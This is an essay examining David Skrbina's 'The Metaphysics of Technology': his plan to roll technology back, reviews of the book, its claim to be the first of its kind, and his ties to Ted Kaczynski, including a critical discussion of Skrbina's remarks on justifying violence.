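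The history of invention offers better evidence for inevitability. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, and people in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming independently. Some inventions probably become very likely once the right knowledge and needs exist. But potters in ancient Mexico made toys with wheels, and nobody there built carts, perhaps because there were no oxen or horses to pull them. Even the use of the wheel depended on local circumstances. A general trend toward order might make some kind of advanced technology likely, but people in 1850 could not have used it to predict that steamboats would have dangerous boilers, and people today cannot use it to predict which machines will exist in a century.

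### Creative reconstruction

Skrbina proposes using the time that remains for "creative reconstruction", the deliberate dismantling of advanced technology. He told Marshall that it would mean a much simpler society, probably with no electricity or fossil fuels and with many fewer people. He thinks this could gain humanity "perhaps decades, perhaps centuries, perhaps millennia", and he calls it the best hope for long-term survival.

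Skrbina proposed to Hsu that people gradually roll technology back over about a hundred years, to roughly the level of 1200. That date marks the end of his anthropogenic phase, the last period in which, by his account, tools served people. People would still have books but no printing. When Hsu's co-host asked how intellectual life would survive, Skrbina pointed to ancient Athens, which managed with simple machines and four or five metals. He also conceded that 1200 might not be far enough back and that the best state for people and the planet might be the one before farming.

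The smaller population is central to the plan. Nitrogen fertilizer, which is made largely from fossil fuels, feeds about half the world's people by common estimates. Skrbina puts the population in 1200 at about 400 million, against about 8 billion now. To return to that number in a century through low birth rates alone, each generation would have to be about two-fifths the size of the last. Women everywhere would need to average fewer than one child each, a level South Korea and very few other places have reached. Skrbina says a gradual rollback would be "relatively humane", but he admitted to Hsu that whether it would be a net gain "remains to be seen". He puts the burden of proof on people who want to continue with advanced technology.

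Hsu and his co-host objected that a country that gave up advanced technology would be at the mercy of any country that kept it, and that enforcing a ban on satellites and nuclear weapons might require both. Skrbina answered that countries could retreat from advanced technology together and check on one another, as they do in nuclear disarmament, with penalties for those that refused. He compared the first stage to a United Nations agreement and thought that countries would probably reach one only after a near-catastrophe.

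The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a partial precedent for Skrbina's plan. Governments used it to phase out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shows that countries can withdraw a profitable technology together. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and under Skrbina's plan there would be no advanced substitute for electricity.

### Can people resist a law of nature?

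People often resist natural tendencies. Heat flows from warm things to cold ones, but a refrigerator keeps milk cold for as long as someone supplies the power. It therefore makes sense to say that people can resist a law "at least for awhile." The refrigerator doesn't break the laws of thermodynamics, because it releases more heat into the kitchen than it takes from the milk.

Resisting technology is harder to fit into Skrbina's system, because the resistance has to come from people, and he says the drive to advance technology is part of their structure. Someone holding back a boulder has muscles that push against gravity. Skrbina told Marshall that we "literally cannot help ourselves", which would leave people with nothing to push back with, but a little later in the same answer he said they can "willingly oppose" the process. If they can, "must" describes a strong temptation rather than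 a necessity.

The pantechnical thesis adds to this difficulty. Skrbina counts every act of ordering as technology, and creative reconstruction, a century-long programme of planned dismantling with inspections and penalties, would be an act of ordering. People who carried it out would therefore be continuing the cosmic process rather than opposing it. This might make the book consistent, but the law would then be compatible with both more machines and fewer, so it could not show that people lack control over which happens.

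Skrbina allows that people might hold off the law for millennia, and he could say that it settles only the long run. But no government or family plans that far ahead, so over any period that matters to a political decision, the outcome would depend on what people chose to do.

Skrbina's view is most coherent if "semi-autonomous" means that people still have some control over technology, are losing it as the system grows, and will have none once machines can maintain and improve themselves. This reading explains why he thinks the matter is urgent and why he asks whether technological regression is "still possible". It also fits his description of governments and armies that press ahead because their rivals do. Treaties could not change a law of nature such as gravity, but they have sometimes slowed this kind of competition, and Skrbina himself suggests them as a remedy.

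This version is a claim about recent history, so Skrbina would have to support it with evidence about particular institutions and machines. Hughes's idea of momentum would help him more than the expansion of the universe. This version would also leave him with a practical problem after the rollback. Europeans took about five centuries to get from the technology of 1200 to a working steam engine. Their descendants would still have books describing how to build one, and each generation would have to decide again not to.

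## How was the book received?

Philosophers have published very little about the book. Its page on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists one review, Dave Seng's *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology* (2016), and there seem to be no others.

The page also lists similar works, including Sadjad Soltanzadeh's article "A Practically Useful Metaphysics of Technology" (2019). The article is not a review of Skrbina's book and its abstract doesn't mention him, though the title sounds like a reply. Soltanzadeh objects to philosophers who begin by separating artefacts from everything else, because he thinks the distinction is of little practical use in making decisions. He would start from activities instead. Skrbina also plays down the distinction, but his reason is that nature makes things too. Two other works on the list date from 1971 and 1993, so they can't be responses to the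 book.

The lack of reviews does not show that philosophers read the book and rejected it. Many academic books get only one or two reviews, and this one cost $145 in hardcover. Skrbina also worked in a style that, by his own account, most of his colleagues had given up.

### Seng's review

Seng, of the University of Arizona, calls the book an important contribution and says Skrbina covers the field's literature and history very well. He agrees that few critics of technology have given their criticism a metaphysical basis. He welcomes the return of questions that he thinks philosophers had forgotten or decided were unanswerable, such as whether people have free will, whether evolution has a direction, and how mind fits into nature. He expects the book to work well in classroom discussions.

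The reviewer mostly praises Skrbina's questions. He spends much of the three-page review on summary and never says that he finds the pantechnical thesis convincing. He makes at least one mistake, calling Andrew Feenberg "Joel", but he gives page numbers for his quotations so that readers can check them.

Seng's main objection is that Skrbina places the human role within a larger metaphysical context, when Seng thinks the human context is the larger one. The twentieth century brought both the greatest technical advances and some of the worst destruction in history, but technology has also cured diseases and kept distant families in touch. Seng quotes the philosopher William Barrett, who thought that people carry their own "mixture of good and evil" over into technology. He concludes that people need to learn to use technology wisely, and that ignoring its relationship with society and culture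 is a serious mistake.

Skrbina does not appear to have answered Seng, so his replies here are reconstructions from his interviews. He could point out that "Praxis", the longer part of his book, is about technology in the human world. He could also accept that technology brings both good and harm, but argue that the harm outweighs the good. He told Hsu that technological society helps to produce cancer, obesity, antibiotic-resistant infections and psychological disorders, so some of its cures only repair its own damage. When Hsu's co-host brought up Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined, Skrbina answered that nobody would get hurt in a perfect prison either, but the inmates would still be enslaved. He added that the risk of a catastrophe makes technology a loss overall, regardless of short-term statistics.

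The point about catastrophe is the best part of this reply, because a long record of benefits would matter little if the same process eventually killed everyone. But the strength of the point depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Skrbina gave Hsu no estimate.

His evidence about everyday life is weaker. He argued that total suffering must have grown since 1200 because there are ten to twenty times as many people, but by that reasoning total happiness must have grown too. He also said that the ancient Greeks had no word for depression, but Hippocratic doctors used *melancholia* for lasting fear or sadness. And in 1200 perhaps half of all children died before they grew up, whereas today about 96 percent live to age five.

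The co-host also pointed out that most people would not choose to live a thousand years ago. Skrbina replied that people tend to see the benefits of technology and miss its drawbacks, and that this is not an issue where "you survey the masses". His answer gives Seng's complaint some support because he is proposing to change how everyone lives, though he may be right that people misjudge their own interests.

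The co-host then gave Skrbina better evidence than Skrbina had given. Settlers' children captured by Native Americans often did not want to come home, while Native Americans captured by settlers usually did. That suggests people can prefer a simpler life once they have tried it. But the co-host thought the attraction was equality and a sense of purpose, which a society might be able to offer without giving up electricity.

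### Is the pantechnikon mystical?

According to Seng, Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger, Borgmann and others of mysticism. Seng finds it hard to see how Skrbina avoids the same charge, since Skrbina believes in a universal, "pantheistic" Techne-Logos that drives everything that comes into being. (Pantheism is the view that God and the universe are the same.) In Seng's summary, the pantechnikon has its own intentions, is fixated on energy and power, and cannot be stopped.

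Skrbina's best reply to the charge of mysticism would be that he gives reasons, while a mystic would appeal to special insight. He told Marshall that there is "an interesting physics behind" his version of the Greek Logos. He could also turn the charge against the opponents of panpsychism, since he thinks they are the ones who believe in miracles.

This reply works for the energy flows, but Seng was asking about an intelligence that strives for order, and the physics does not include one. Seng also had some reason to use the word "pantheistic", because the title of Skrbina's chapter on the Greeks puts *theos* (Greek for "god") beside technê and logos.

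Skrbina made the charge harder to answer by endorsing the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that nobody could ever disprove panpsychism. Skrbina told Marshall that this puts the theory in an "insurmountable position". A scientist would count that as a weakness, because a theory that fits any possible evidence predicts nothing. But nobody can test the opposite view either, since no instrument could show that a stone has no experience at all. Both views are speculative metaphysics, which people can defend by argument without being mystics.

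But if Skrbina's own theory is speculation and not mysticism, he should grant that the people he criticizes are also speculating. Ellul is an especially odd target for the charge of mysticism, because readers can check his account of technique against real hospitals and factories. Seng's objection is therefore strongest as a complaint that Skrbina applies a double standard.

### Was it the first book on the subject?

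The publisher's abstract calls Skrbina's work "the first-ever book-length treatment of the topic". Seng says more cautiously that it is "possibly the first" book-length attempt to give technology a metaphysical grounding.

Carl Mitcham's *Philosophy of Technology* (2005), an encyclopedia survey of the field, includes several earlier candidates. Ernst Kapp published the first book with "philosophy of technology" in its title in 1877. He argued that tools extend the human body, so that a hammer is a kind of fist and a railway a kind of circulatory system. That is a general account of what technology is, though Mitcham describes it as a theory of culture.

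Dessauer is a much clearer case, because his theory of invention is hard to call anything but metaphysics. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon followed in 1958 with *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, which is about how machines exist and evolve.

Mario Bunge, an Argentine-Canadian philosopher of science, is a weaker candidate. Mitcham credits him with a "systematic metaphysics" of technology, but it appeared in 1985 in a volume that also dealt with biology and social science. Heidegger's main work on the subject is an essay, and the 1971 and 1993 pieces on PhilArchive's list, both with "metaphysics of technology" in their titles, are journal articles.

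The publisher's claim is wrong as stated, and Seng's version is probably wrong too. The abstract says that Dessauer and Juenger looked for the metaphysical basis of technology "with varying success", and both did so in books.

The mistake is more understandable from someone writing in English. Mitcham notes that Anglo-American philosophers have largely ignored Dessauer and Simondon, and Simondon's book did not come out in a full English translation until 2017. A narrower claim might still be true, for example that Skrbina wrote the first book in English to argue that the whole universe is a technical process.

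### Interviews and the connection with Kaczynski

Skrbina has probably reached more people through interviews than through the book. Marshall, who interviews philosophers for the website 3:16, doesn't mention Kaczynski in his introduction to their interview. He mostly asked Skrbina to explain his views, including the pantechnikon and panpsychism. At one point he noted that some philosophers doubt the need for a metaphysics of technology, and asked, "Why are they wrong?" The interview is a good source for what Skrbina thinks, but not an independent assessment.

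The podcasts usually start with Kaczynski. Hsu introduced *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings that Skrbina helped compile, as perhaps Skrbina's best-known work, and Skrbina himself brought up *The Metaphysics of Technology*. The notes for SOF Cast's *David Skrbina on Ted Kaczynski, Technological Slavery & Eco-Theology* do not mention the metaphysics book. According to the notes, Skrbina and Kaczynski "published" the collection together, which may be misleading, since it contains Kaczynski's manifesto and essays, along with his letters to Skrbina, who was questioning his views.

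This pattern predates the book. When the *Chronicle of Higher Education* ran an article about Skrbina called "The Unabomber's Pen Pal", Ivakhiv (2012) remarked in *Panpsychism in the news?* that a philosopher evidently gets press for publishing the Unabomber, not for working on panpsychism.

Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, recounts that Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 in a 17-year bombing campaign. In 1995 he got the *Washington Post* to publish his 35,000-word manifesto. His brother and sister-in-law recognized the ideas, the police arrested him in 1996, and he died in prison in 2023. The manifesto still sells well, and in November 2026 one of his letters spread widely online because he had predicted that artificial intelligence would end human-centred mathematics.

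Skrbina agrees with much of Kaczynski's criticism of technology. As he explained the argument to Hsu, people evolved to live in small hunter-gatherer groups, and industrial society makes them live in ways that do not suit them. It treats the resulting stress with drugs and entertainment because it cannot remove the cause. Meanwhile, technology grows more powerful and harder to control, until it threatens civilization or the planet. Kaczynski concluded that people cannot reform the system and should bring it down as soon as possible.

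Hsu objected that these are two separate arguments, since people could be happy in cities and still blow themselves up, or be miserable on farms that endanger nobody. Skrbina answered that connecting the two takes a unified metaphysical analysis, which he had tried to provide in his book. This is the clearest statement he has given of what his metaphysics adds to Kaczynski. But he then explained the connection psychologically, saying that minds that evolved for small groups and short-term problems are bad at managing global, long-term ones. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't depend on his claim that the universe is a pantechnikon.

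Kaczynski wanted a revolution, but Skrbina, who does not condone the bombings, prefers a gradual, peaceful rollback of technology because a rapid collapse would kill a great many people.

Skrbina is less convincing when he separates Kaczynski's ideas from his violence. He told Hsu that the two are "completely separate" and that Kaczynski never advocated violence in his writings. But Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that he had needed to kill people to get his message before the public. Skrbina also told Hsu that Kaczynski sent the bombs to become notorious enough to get the manifesto published.

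Hsu then asked whether someone who accepts Kaczynski's view of the danger can still say the killings were wrong. Skrbina called it "an open question". He said a strictly utilitarian view, which judges actions only by their consequences, could justify killing some people if it saved the planet. He added that he had not made that argument himself and that most reasonable thinkers would say there is still time to act in other ways. But he said the case could become stronger as a catastrophe came closer.

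In that conversation, he opposed such killing because of present circumstances and did not rule it out in principle. He could have given better answers. Most moral philosophers who are not utilitarians think it is wrong to murder people for publicity, however good the cause. Even a utilitarian would have to ask whether the killing worked, and Kaczynski's bombs did not noticeably slow technology.

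None of these commentators dismisses the book because of Kaczynski. Seng never mentions him. Hsu came closest when he suggested that Skrbina was in some sense "the instrument that Kaczynski tried to create by killing people", but he was questioning whether to publicize a murderer's ideas, and he went on to debate those ideas on their merits. Skrbina replied that the ideas are thousands of years old and do not belong to Kaczynski. Skrbina and Kaczynski had also both read Ellul, so some of the resemblance between them comes from a shared source.
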